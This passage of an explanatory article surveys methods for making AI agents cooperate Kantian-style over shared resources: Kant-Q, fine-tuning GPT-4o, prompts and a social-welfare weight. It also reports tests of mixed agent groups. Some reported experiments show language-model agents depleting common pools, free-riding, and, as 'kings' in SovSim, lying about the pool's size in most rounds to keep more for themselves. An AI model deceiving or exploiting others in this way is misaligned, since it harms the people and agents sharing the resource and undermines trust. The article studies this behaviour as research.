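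Following the rule also requires more knowledge than answering Roemer's simple question. An agent has to know what every other agent would earn at the Nash equilibrium and compare its own gains with theirs. The comparison is easy if payoffs are in tons of fish, but harder if one agent fishes for profit and another to feed a family. In Grillo's second version, the players avoid such comparisons by measuring their progress towards an agreed target, but they must first agree on the target, which may be most of the difficulty.

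Measuring gains from the Nash equilibrium also preserves any advantages the players have there. In Grillo's example, the poorer player contributes 19% of its income and the richer one 60%. Many people would accept that division, but they might object if the richer player were the one who could afford to contribute nothing. The rule would preserve that player's advantage in the same way.

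## Training agents to choose as if for everyone

Roemer's theory describes how an agent that chooses as if for everyone would act, but a developer still has to build such an agent. Since 2025, researchers have tried a new learning rule, extra training for language models, prompts, and formulas for choosing among a model's suggestions. All of these differ from the usual approach, in which each agent learns by trial and error which actions benefit it most.

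### What agents learn by themselves

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually learns to choose those that bring higher rewards. When several programs learn at once, the simplest approach is independent learning, in which each program treats the others as part of its environment. This approach tends to work poorly in a commons.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained agents to gather apples on a grid, where apples grew back faster if more of them remained nearby. At each step, an empty spot had a 10% chance of regrowing an apple if more than four were nearby, a 1% chance if one or two were, and no chance if none were. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without depleting the apples.

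For about the first 900 rounds of play, groups of agents moved more or less at random and left plenty of apples to regrow. Then every agent became good at finding apples, and together they stripped the map, which left them all worse off. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

The harvest later recovered because the agents learned to remove one another from the game, not because they learned restraint. Each had a beam that could remove another agent for 25 steps. They learned to use it when apples were scarce, then used it more and more often, which left fewer agents harvesting at any moment and let the apples last. When the researchers took the beam away, the agents learned much less sustainable behavior. When only one agent out of twelve had the beam, it drove the others out of a territory and harvested there sustainably, while the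 rest depleted most of the map. Restraint appeared where an agent could keep the benefits for itself, which is consistent with Hardin's case for private property.

The learning programs that Bharadwaj and colleagues put on GovSim's lake had no beam. The heavy randomness in their training could have made restraint pointless, but even when only a tenth of their moves were random, they still requested 43 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. At that level, four agents that otherwise took 10 tons each would have taken about 44 tons between them, so a fifth agent could have fished almost sustainably.

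The programs' starting point probably matters more. They began with random preferences over eight catches between 0 and 50 tons, which average about 21 tons. Each program therefore initially faced four others requesting about 85 tons in total from a full lake. The best response to such requests is to ask for as much as possible. All five programs could learn this at the same time, and their large requests then kept it the best response.

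### How Kant-Q works

Bharadwaj and colleagues built their own algorithm, Kant-Q, on Q-learning, the method that the failed programs used. A Q-learning agent keeps a table that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. An entry that would stand for "the lake is full and I take 10 tons" in an ordinary table stands for "the lake is full and everyone takes 10 tons" in a Kant-Q table, so a Kant-Q table has no entry for taking 50 tons while the others take 10.

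Each month, every agent goes through the same steps:

1. It looks at the stock and chooses the catch with the highest value in its table. With a probability of ε, it picks a catch at random instead, so that it keeps exploring.
2. It receives its fish and sees next month's stock.
3. It receives a match bit, a signal that is 1 if all the agents asked for the same amount and 0 if they didn't.
4. If the bit is 1, it updates the entry for that stock and that catch.
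5. If the bit is 0, it leaves its table as it was.

The update is

Q(s, ā) ← (1 − α)Q(s, ā) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ā′)],

where s is the stock, ā means that everyone takes a, r is the agent's own catch, s′ is the next stock and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is over all the common catches the agents could take next month. The step size α shrinks each time the agent updates that entry. The agent never learns the rules of the game, what the others caught or what is in their tables.

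With γ at 0.9, the entry for everyone taking 20 tons from a full lake settles at 20, because the fishing then ends. The entry for everyone taking 10 settles at 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. A lone agent that takes 50 tons receives them, but the match bit is 0 that month, so the agent learns nothing from the catch.

Kant-Q converges because each agent faces the same learning problem as a sole owner who sets one catch for all five boats. For an ordinary learner, the value of taking 10 tons keeps changing as the other agents change their behavior. A Kant-Q agent updates only when everyone has taken the same amount, so the next stock and the expected catch depend only on the current stock and that amount. The other agents' behavior affects only how often it can update.

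Mathematicians solved the sole owner's problem long ago. Applying the expected update to the whole table multiplies its largest error by at most γ, so repeated updates bring the table towards a single correct set of values. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a 1994 theorem by John Tsitsiklis to show that the table still converges when the agent updates one entry at a time from noisy experience, provided that it keeps updating every entry. Because the agents are all in the same position, their tables converge to the same values. The best action according to those values is a Kantian equilibrium.

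The proof leaves one gap in practice. If two common catches are exactly equally good, tiny differences between the tables can keep some agents choosing one and the rest choosing the other indefinitely.

Bharadwaj and colleagues first tested Kant-Q on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two agents that explored independently. Both learned to always cooperate, whereas ordinary Q-learners learned to always defect. Agents using Friend-Q, an older method in which each agent assumes that the other will help it, also learned to always defect, because an agent's payoff is highest when it defects and its partner cooperates.

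### The fishery with 5 and 200 agents

On the lake, the results depended on how the agents explored. With independent exploration, each agent chose half of its moves at random, separately from the others. With shared exploration, every move in training was random, but the agents agreed before play on a seed, the number that starts a random number generator, so they all drew the same sequence of catches.

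The researchers scaled the lake to the number of agents and trained each group for a million steps. They then switched off exploration and let the agents fish a full lake for up to twelve months. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Method | Months, 5 agents | Tons each, 5 agents | Months, 200 agents | Tons each, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
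| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Independent Q-learning, half of moves random | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Team reward, a tenth of moves random | 12 | 113 | 1 | 20 |
| Team reward, half of moves random | 12 | 2 | 5.4 | 48 |

Kant-Q with shared exploration reached the best common plan in every run, even with 200 agents. Without the shared seed, it barely learned, because the agents almost never chose the same catch. If no agent currently prefers a certain catch, each has a 1/16 chance of picking it, so five agents all pick it about once in a million tries. For 200 agents, the odds are about 1 in 10<sup>240</sup>. The proof of convergence also covers independent exploration, but only if the agents have unlimited time.

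With the shared seed, the agents match at every step, so the match bit is always 1 and contributes nothing in the version that succeeded. Ordinary Q-learners with the same seed would also take the same catch as one another every month, receive the same rewards and make the same updates, so they would learn the same Q-table as the Kant-Q agents and fish just as sustainably. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their ordinary learners only with independent exploration, so the contrast in the table is mostly evidence for the effect of the shared seed, not of Kant-Q's learning rule. The prisoner's dilemma is better evidence for the rule, because both kinds of learner explored independently there and only the Kant-Q agents cooperated.

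Agents that share the seed cooperate because they never see anyone take more than the rest during training, so they never learn that an agent could gain by doing so alone. That may be good enough for copies of one program under one developer, but it means the developer set them up to act in unison before they learned anything.

Identical sets of actions also matter. Every agent chose from the same eight catches, which happened to include the ideal 10 tons. If one boat could take only multiples of 4 tons and another only multiples of 5, the same random number would give them different catches, and they would rarely match. The agents must also see the same state. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that two agents following a common rule such as tit-for-tat can act differently when each sees the game from its own side, and Kant-Q's table can't represent such rules.

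Each team-reward learner received the group's average catch as its reward instead of its own catch. With five agents and few random moves, the learners came close to the best result, but they split the fish unevenly, with an equality score of 0.70. The average doesn't depend on who catches the fish, so nothing in their training favored equal shares.

The agents were sensitive to randomness because their deliberate requests had to compensate for the random ones. If half of all moves are random, the random requests alone total about 53 tons a month, more than the 50 the lake can replace. The best the agents can do with their other moves is to request nothing. They learned to do almost exactly that, so hardly anyone fished once the random moves stopped. With 30% random moves, the same reasoning leaves room for 5.2 tons per deliberate request, and the agents averaged 5.2. Among 200 agents, a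 single catch hardly changes the average, so each agent has great difficulty telling whether its own restraint helped.

A developer who knows the rules of the lake can find the best common catch with a standard calculation and doesn't need these methods. Kant-Q is useful when nobody knows the rules in advance but all the agents are alike and will follow the same procedure.

### Fine-tuning a language model

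Developers can fine-tune a language model by training it further on a small set of examples. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o. They trained one to act like *homo economicus*, which cares only about its own payoff, and the other to act like Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis* with κ set to 0.5, which gives equal weight to its expected payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy.

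The training data came from a single game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Each player is equally likely to have either role and must decide in advance whether to cooperate when moving first, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects.

Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 65 each and mutual defection 25 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 10. Lu and colleagues set the agents' beliefs to match how people had played in an earlier experiment, where 33% cooperated as first mover. Consider a player that plans to cooperate when moving first, and compare repaying cooperation with exploiting it. Exploiting it gains 25 points, but only if the player moves second and the other cooperates, so the expected gain is

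½ × 0.33 × 25 ≈ 4.1.

If both players used the exploiting strategy, each would get 90 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 50 instead of 65. *Homo economicus* considers only the 4.1-point gain, while *Homo moralis* gives the gain and the 15-point loss a weight of one half each, and so cooperates.

Each version of the model learned from 400 examples with different payoffs. Each example described the game, worked through the calculation and gave the best strategy. In 80% of them, Lu and colleagues chose payoffs for which other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, would lead to a different answer.

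They then had the models play six versions of the game 50 times each and estimated the κ that best fitted the models' choices in this game and two others.

| Player | Cooperated as first mover | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Estimated κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 97% | 98% | 2% | 0.05 |
| Trained as *homo economicus* | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.17 |
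| Trained as *homo moralis* | 98% | 89% | 6% | 0.41 |

GPT-4o already cooperated nearly all the time before it was trained as *homo moralis*, so training didn't make it more cooperative. Training instead changed how it responded to different payoffs. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation gave each player only 45, while a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator 10. Two players who both exploited cooperation would average 50, so even a universalizing agent should defect after the other player cooperates. GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time in that position before training and 32% afterwards. In the other five versions, where universalizing favors cooperation, the trained model always cooperated after the other player did. This is good evidence that the model learned something about the calculation and not just a general tendency to cooperate.

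The training carried over only partly to other games. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with very little. Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player would propose an unequal split and accept any offer. The model trained as *homo moralis* always proposed an equal split, and it accepted the worst offer only 2% of the time, although rejecting that offer cost it money. The model trained as *homo economicus* also departed from its expected behavior. It returned money to an investor 55% of the time in a trust game, when it should have kept everything.

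The clearest mismatch between the trained preference and the model's behavior came in a pricing game, where two sellers set prices repeatedly. A seller that chose the price it would like both to charge would set the monopoly price. When the prompt stressed competition, the model trained as *homo moralis* instead charged less than selfish sellers would in equilibrium. Low prices help customers, but the preference it was trained on counts only the sellers' profits, so the model may have picked up a broader idea of what a moral agent does. The example also shows that universalizing within a group isn't always good for people outside it, because sellers who did it properly would be colluding.

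None of these games has a resource that can run out, so it is unknown whether the trained models would take less from a shared lake. The tests also limited answers to 20 characters, which left the models no room to write out calculations like those in the training examples. This limit may explain some of the inconsistencies.

### Describing the procedure in a prompt

Lu and colleagues first tried to get the same behavior without training. Their instructions described the agent as either purely self-interested or balancing self-interest with Kantian universalizability. GPT-4o cooperated at high rates under both descriptions, and its choices didn't follow the payoffs as either preference would require. The descriptions contained no formula or procedure, so the model had to infer what they implied.

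Samoylenko, in *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, had more success with a shared resource. In this 2026 experiment, language-model agents draw on a limited pool of computing power, as several agents running on one local machine might. Some agents have instructions to maximize their own payoff. Samoylenko added Kantian agents, which have instructions to consider what would happen if the relevant others acted on the same rule, to see whether strategies and payoffs improved. The results suggest that language models can reproduce Kantian reasoning and that it may be useful in practice, though with several qualifications.

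However, the outcome depended on how the prompt specified the Kantian agent. I'd expect some dependence, because the instruction leaves open who the relevant others are and what counts as the same rule. An agent with a short job might universalize "use as much as the job needs", while one with a long job might prefer "use an equal share". Both rules are universal, but the first overloads the machine if the jobs are large enough.

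Weaker models also appeared more effective than stronger ones in some cases, so a more capable model may not universalize better when told to. A weaker model might follow a Kantian instruction more literally, or it might request less for unrelated reasons.

### A weight on the group's welfare

An agent can also hold back because it cares about the group, without asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, worked out how much it must care. In their game, n agents draw on a resource with a capacity of C, such as a limit on how many requests a service accepts. Agent i demands x<sub>i</sub>, and the total demand is X. If X is larger than C, everyone shares the damage, so each agent's payoff is

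R<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> − (β/n) max(0, X − C),

where β measures how severe the congestion is. The agent chooses its demand to maximize

(1 − λ)R<sub>i</sub> + λW/n,

where W is the sum of everyone's payoffs and λ is the agent's social weight. A λ of 0 makes it selfish, and a λ of 1 makes it care only about the group's average.

Once the resource is overloaded, one more unit of demand changes the agent's own payoff by 1 − β/n and the group's total by 1 − β. With β between 1 and n, the agent gains while the group loses. The agent stops gaining from extra demand, by its own weighted measure, when

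(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n ≤ 0.

Multiplying by n and collecting the terms gives n − β ≤ λ(n − 1), so the critical weight is

λ* = (n − β)/(n − 1).

With five agents and a severity of 1.6, λ* is 0.85. An agent that gives the group's average a weight of 0.8 and its own payoff a weight of 0.2 will therefore still overload the system. λ* also rises with group size. For 100 agents at the same severity, it is above 0.99, because each agent's effect on the average is tiny.

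Universalizing avoids most of this problem. Suppose *homo moralis* plays the same game. When it imagines adding a unit of demand, it imagines everyone adding one, so the moral part of its payoff changes by the full 1 − β instead of a small fraction of it. The same steps give a critical κ of

κ* = (n − β)/(β(n − 1)).

The degree of universalization an agent needs in order to hold back is about 0.53 in a group of five and 0.62 in a group of 100, and it never exceeds 1/β. A moderate degree is therefore enough even in a large group, where an agent that instead gives weight to the average payoff would have to care about almost nothing else.

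Mumcu and Yilmaz tested their formula with five small language models, such as Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Five agents shared a capacity of 20 units for 20 steps, and λ was raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Overloads were common at low values of λ and fell sharply as it approached 0.85, although some models improved earlier and more gradually than others. With one model, they also raised the severity to 3, which lowers λ* to 0.5. The resource was then persistently overloaded when λ was below 0.5 and safe when it was 0.5 or higher.

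The language models did little of the deciding in this test. They suggested possible demands, a formula scored each suggestion for its private and social value, and the program picked the one with the best weighted score. The seemingly precise confirmation therefore shows mainly that the scoring formula works as designed. It provides little evidence about whether a language model would weigh the group's welfare this way itself.

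The private score also differs from the payoff in the theorem, because it is the agent's demand divided by the largest demand allowed, with nothing subtracted for its share of the damage. The weight at which the program switches to restraint therefore depends on that maximum, which doesn't appear in λ*. If the maximum were 10 units and the social score were welfare divided by capacity, the switch would come at about 0.77 for the lower severity and 0.5 for the higher one. The direction of the shift supports the theory, but the close match with 0.85 may be partly coincidence.

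Recent models don't seem to have enough social weight by default. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) estimated this weight from two-player games in which the prompt asked for neither selfish nor prosocial behavior. They used a different formula, but converted to the scale from 0 to 1, their estimates are about 0.9 for GPT-4o, 0.2 for GPT-5.4, and zero for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. Only GPT-4o's weight was clearly above zero. The thresholds for the congestion game don't apply directly to these games, but the gap between GPT-4o and the newer models is large.

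A plain instruction can make up for much of this. Huang and colleagues also ran a version of GovSim's fishery in which they told some agents to maximize their own payoff and others to maximize the group's total catch. Giving all five agents the group instruction, rather than none, extended average survival by about four months and cut over-usage by 31 percentage points. If the five fishermen are identical, this instruction and a Kantian one should lead to the same catch.

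### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much a developer has to know and in how much the developer can rely on afterwards.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q | Agents in identical positions with the same actions, a match signal and, for more than a few agents, a shared seed | The agents learn the best common plan, if all of them use Kant-Q and the plan is unique |
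| Fine-tuning as *homo moralis* | Training examples with known payoffs, and the ability to retrain the model | Nothing beyond what tests show |
| Kantian prompt | A model that can work out what the rule implies | Nothing, and the wording matters |
| Socially-Weighted Alignment | The capacity, the severity, the number of agents and an estimate of the others' demand | No agent gains from adding to an overload once λ reaches λ*, if the scores match the payoffs |
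| Prompt to maximize the group's total | A model that can work out what is best for the group | Nothing beyond what tests show |

Only the methods that use a formula to choose come with a proof, and they need either a resource simple enough to put into a formula or agents similar enough to act as a single agent. Fine-tuning and prompts could in principle carry over to resources that nobody has modeled, where a general habit of universalizing would be most valuable. The evidence for such a habit is weak so far, because the one model that researchers trained to universalize did so reliably only in the game it was trained on.

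The proofs also assume that everyone follows the method, so Kant-Q's guarantee no longer holds if even one agent always overfishes. Some researchers instead train agents whose cooperation depends on how the others behave. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes agents based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions influence what the other agent learns. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with one another and with a partner that always cooperated, and they defected against a partner that always defected.

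## Groups in which not every agent reasons the same way

An agent that chooses as if it were deciding for everyone leaves part of the resource untouched, and in a group where others reason differently, another agent may take that part. The size of the resulting loss depends on how many of the others are selfish.

### Selfish agents among Kantian ones

In the one-season commons with a and b both equal to 1 and five agents, an agent that harvests x earns x(1 − X), where X is the total harvest. If all five harvest the Kantian amount, a/(2bN) = 0.1, the total is 0.5 and each agent earns 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05.

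Suppose one agent picks its selfish best response while the other four keep to 0.1. The four harvest 0.4 in total, so the selfish agent's best harvest is (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The group's total rises to 0.7, and the return on each unit falls to 0.3. The selfish agent earns 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and each of the others earns 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

With two selfish agents, each must also allow for the other. The three Kantian agents take 0.3, so

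x = (1 − 0.3 − x)/2, which gives x = 0.7/3 ≈ 0.233.

The total is now about 0.767 and the return about 0.233. Each selfish agent earns 0.233 × 0.233 ≈ 0.054, and each Kantian agent earns about 0.023. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Selfish agents | Return per unit | Each selfish agent earns | Each Kantian agent earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | 0.050 | 0.250 |
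| 1 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.054 | 0.023 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0.180 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.028 | – | 0.139 |

In a group of four Kantian agents and one selfish agent, each Kantian agent still earns slightly more than the 0.028 it would get if all five were selfish. With three Kantian agents and two selfish ones, each Kantian agent earns less than 0.028. In every row, though, a Kantian agent would gain by becoming selfish. For example, if one other agent is already selfish, switching raises its payoff from 0.030 to 0.054.

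In a lake where the fish grow back, one agent can end the fishing for everybody by taking too many. A patient selfish agent has a reason not to, because it would lose its own future catch. The main danger is an agent that doesn't care about later months or one that miscalculates.

### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested the first kind with GPT-4o, the best model in their 2024 study. Four agents shared the resource for three months, and then a fifth joined. The researchers told it that it wanted to make money, didn't care whether any fish would be left, and would break rules to get its way. Its indifference to the future amounts to a discount factor near zero.

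The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. The drop in the survival rate is a difference of only three runs out of 15, so it could be chance. All five fishery runs still reached month 12, but none of the pasture or pollution runs did.

The fishery may have survived because the GPT-4o agents caught so little. In ordinary runs, each took only about 6 tons a month. Four agents fishing at that rate take about 24 tons, so a newcomer could take about 26 more without reducing the fish stock of a full lake. In the other two scenarios, GPT-4o agents usually depleted the resource even without a newcomer.

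The comparison has two flaws. The four original agents also received an instruction to care about their village and its people, which agents in the ordinary runs didn't have. The pollution runs lasted 3.4 months on average, so at least one must have collapsed by month 3, before the newcomer harvested anything.

### Strong and weak models on one lake

In 2025, Curvo and colleagues tested groups that mixed different models in the fishery. In single-model groups, GPT-4o-mini agents start by catching 20 tons each, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo agents about 10. The table's figures for the stock in month 2 and the catch that would stop it from shrinking further assume that the models start the same way in mixed groups. The last column shows how long the groups actually lasted, averaged over what appear to be three runs each.

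| Group | Stock in month 2 | Safe catch per agent | Months survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 80 tons | 8 tons | 12 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 60 tons | 6 tons | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 40 tons | 4 tons | 1 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 20 tons | 2 tons | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 80 tons | 8 tons | 3.7 |

Groups of four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent could sustain the fishery, but the average catch over the year was 96 tons, compared with 119 in an all-DeepSeek group. With three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, the fishery survived in only one run, and with two DeepSeek agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, it never did.

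The agents in these groups differ more in ability than in motive. In a conversation that Curvo and colleagues reproduce, the GPT-4o-mini agent explains that it took 20 tons of fish to get ahead, accepts that the lake can't support this, and offers to take 10 from then on. By then the first harvest has already damaged the fish stock, and if three agents have overfished, even partners willing to cooperate have very little left to share.

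The GPT-4-turbo group failed even though it started from the same position as the first group. A likely reason is that 10 tons per agent is the right catch only when the lake is full. If all five agents had settled on 10 tons after the first month, the stock would have gone from 80 to 60 to 20 tons, and the lake would have been empty in month 4, with an average catch of 36 tons per agent. The actual groups lasted 3.7 months and caught 32 tons per agent. So cooperative agents in a mixed group need to recalculate their catch after someone overfishes, because an amount that worked among themselves can now empty the lake.

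### Reasoning models among ordinary ones

Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1 in groups of four, in all five possible proportions. Each group played the public goods game for ten rounds, and they ran each mix 100 times. The agents didn't know how many rounds there would be. After each round, they learned how many of the others had contributed.

All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures appear to be the whole group's gain over ten rounds, which can't exceed 4,000. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so GPT-4o must have contributed about 98% of the time and o1 about 19%.

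In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less. All four players get an equal share of the pot, so in any round a player that keeps its points finishes exactly 100 points ahead of one that contributes. The lead is therefore not evidence that o1 played well, and groups with more o1 agents earned less in total.

GPT-4o's contributions also fell when it was grouped with o1, and they fell further in groups with more o1 agents. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o initially contributed 95% of the time and o1 20%. By the end, the two models behaved similarly, and the group contributed less than half the time. Contributing less limited GPT-4o's losses to o1, but it also left any GPT-4o partner that was still contributing worse off.

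### Which strategies spread

A user who enters o1 in a mixed group earns more than one who enters GPT-4o. If users copy whatever earns more, the less generous choice should spread. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* with three recent small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

Each model wrote strategies under instructions to serve either the group or itself, then turned them into short programs. The programs take little compute to run, so the researchers could test groups of up to 256 agents. Games lasted 20 rounds. The programs couldn't communicate and saw only how many agents had cooperated in the previous round.

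One of the three games has a renewable resource. A restrained agent takes half of its equal share of the stock, and an unrestrained one takes the whole share. If a fraction c of the agents shows restraint in every round, the rules imply that the stock settles at

(3c − 2)/c²

of its maximum. It stays full if everyone holds back and settles at 44% if a quarter don't. Once a third don't, it dwindles to nothing.

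To study copying, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the models and one of the two kinds of instruction. After playing in random groups, each user compared results with one other user and could adopt that user's model and instruction. Doing better gave only a mild advantage in being copied, since the chance of switching was 50% when two users had done equally well and at most 73% when the other had done better. The table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible group outcome to 100% for the best. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit only if at least half the group contributes.

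| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, agents instructed to be selfish became the majority in all three games. Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini agents made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. In the common-pool game, selfish Claude agents (38%) and selfish GPT agents (29%) were the most common.

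Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some happened to consist entirely of group-minded agents, and these groups earned enough to attract imitators. If half the users are group-minded, one in 16 random groups of four has no selfish member. For groups of 64, the chance is below one in 10<sup>19</sup>. Alger and Weibull's condition for *homo moralis* to survive in a large population is similar, since it has to meet its own kind more often than it would by chance.

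Results depended on the model and the game as well as on whether strategies were instructed to be selfish or group-minded. In the public goods game, all-selfish Gemini groups still did well because their strategies cooperated in most rounds, while all-selfish GPT groups came close to the worst possible result. In the common-pool game, 64 group-minded Gemini strategies reached only half of the possible welfare, even with no selfish agents among them. Willis and colleagues kept the models' reasoning effort low to save money, so stronger models might write strategies that cope better with mixed groups.

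### A boss or a king

Agents that run on the same model can also behave differently because they have different powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* studies this with SovSim (Sovereignty over the Commons Simulation), which adapts a laboratory experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles, up to $120.

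In the equal version, all four agents choose at once and can take up to $30 each, in multiples of $3. In the unequal versions, three agents choose first, and the fourth sees what is left before choosing. The fourth agent is either a boss, who can take up to $30 like everyone else, or a king, who can take everything that remains. In the harshest version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it.

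Across eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king that could lie. Survival rates for six of these models, with five runs per version, show how much the models differed.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King that can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
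| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a boss always takes $30, three workers can keep the pool full by taking $9 each instead of $15. GPT-5's groups survived in every run even though the boss took more than an equal share in every round. If a king takes everything the other agents leave, they can't preserve the pool by taking less.

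Yet the king itself usually loses by emptying the pool early. An agent earns a third of each dollar it takes and a quarter of each dollar left at the end of the round. If all four take $15, each earns 5 + 15 = 20 per round. If the king instead takes the $75 the others leave, it earns 25 once and nothing afterwards. The prompts stated how many rounds were left, so a selfish king that trusted the others should have waited until round 12 to empty the pool. The GPT-4o and o3 kings did roughly this in runs that survived. GPT-4o-mini's kings took about $73 in the first round.

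Distrust of subordinates could justify a king taking too much early. It may explain what happened with o4-mini, whose subordinates took more than their share in every round under a king. GPT-4o-mini's subordinates never did this, so distrust doesn't justify its kings' behavior. The models also weren't playing the role of a greedy monarch, since replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels barely changed the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

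When kings could lie, they misstated the pool in 108 of the 115 rounds that the six models played. Most understated it, which encourages the others to take less and leaves more for the king.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" gives a king little guidance, because only one agent can take the remainder. The veil of ignorance works better. When a king takes the last $75, it earns 25 and the other three earn 5 each, an average of 10. An agent that didn't know which position it would hold would prefer equal shares, which give everyone 20, even in the final round.

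### What Kant-Q learns from a defector

Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that Kant-Q neither detects nor punishes an agent that doesn't follow it. The cause is the match bit, which stops an agent from learning anything in a month when any agent asks for more than the others.

Suppose a defector that always asks for 50 tons joins four trained Kant-Q agents on a full lake. The four agents ask for 10 tons each, so 10 tons remain and grow back to 20. In the second month, the defector alone asks for more than the lake holds, and the fishing ends. The match bit is 0 in the first month, so even agents that were still learning would start the second month with their tables unchanged.

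A defector that takes part in training can do more lasting harm. The only catch on which all five agents can match is 50 tons, so the Kant-Q agents update only that entry. Its value for a full lake rises to about 20, each agent's share when they empty the lake. Bharadwaj and colleagues start all entries at random values between 0 and 1, and the entries for smaller catches stay there. Once the Kant-Q agents have matched the defector even once on a full lake, they therefore prefer 50 tons and overfish too, without recognizing the defector or meaning to punish it.

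Foolproof Cooperative Learning, a method from 2020, retaliates against agents that deviate, which Kant-Q does not. However, unlike Kant-Q, it has to estimate the value of every combination of the agents' actions, and it works only if the agents meet repeatedly.

### Testing whether the others reason alike

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest having Kant-Q test whether the other agents are Kantian and switch to its selfish best response if they aren't. They don't specify the test, and the match bit is too crude to serve as one. When half of all moves are random during training, five Kant-Q agents that prefer the same catch would match in only about 6% of months. After training, a 0 would be better evidence of a deviation, but it wouldn't show which agents had deviated or whether they had taken too much or too little.

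An agent that knew how fish regrow could learn more from the stock. If a full lake falls to 80 tons after regrowth, the group must have taken 60. But the lake refills completely after any total catch up to 50 tons, so small deviations stay hidden if others are fishing cautiously. Kant-Q is meant for agents that don't know the rules, and they would first have to learn them or see one another's catches.

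The test would also need to count defectors. In the one-season example with one selfish agent, the other four have at least three options:

| What the other four do | Each of the four earns | The selfish agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Keep taking 0.1 each | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| Choose the best common harvest for the four, treating the fifth agent's as fixed | 0.028 | 0.111 |
| Each choose a selfish best response | 0.028 | 0.028 |

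If the agents meet only once, the four do best to tolerate the selfish agent. If they universalize among themselves, they cut back to make room for it, which only rewards it. With two selfish agents, the fallback raises the other three agents' payoff from 0.023 to 0.028.

In a repeated game, the fallback can also deter. An agent that turns selfish among four Kantian ones gains 0.04 in that round. If the others then fall back for good, it loses about 0.022 in every later round. Restraint pays when

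0.022γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 0.04,

so when γ is at least about 0.64.

Past catches can't fully reveal how an agent reasons, because on GovSim's lake a patient selfish agent and a Kantian one may fish alike until they know it is the last month. Agents that can read one another's programs could check one another's reasoning more directly. A tester could ask language models what they would do in hypothetical cases, such as a known final month, but their answers might not match what they later do.

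One agent's mistake can hurt the whole group because falling back looks just like defecting. If an agent wrongly decides that the others are selfish and raises its harvest to 0.3, the others' tests will correctly report a selfish agent. Once they fall back too, all five earn 0.028 instead of 0.05, although all were willing to cooperate. A shorter fallback would limit the damage but deter defection less. If the agents return to 0.1 after two rounds, only those with a γ of at least 0.93 have a selfish reason to hold back.

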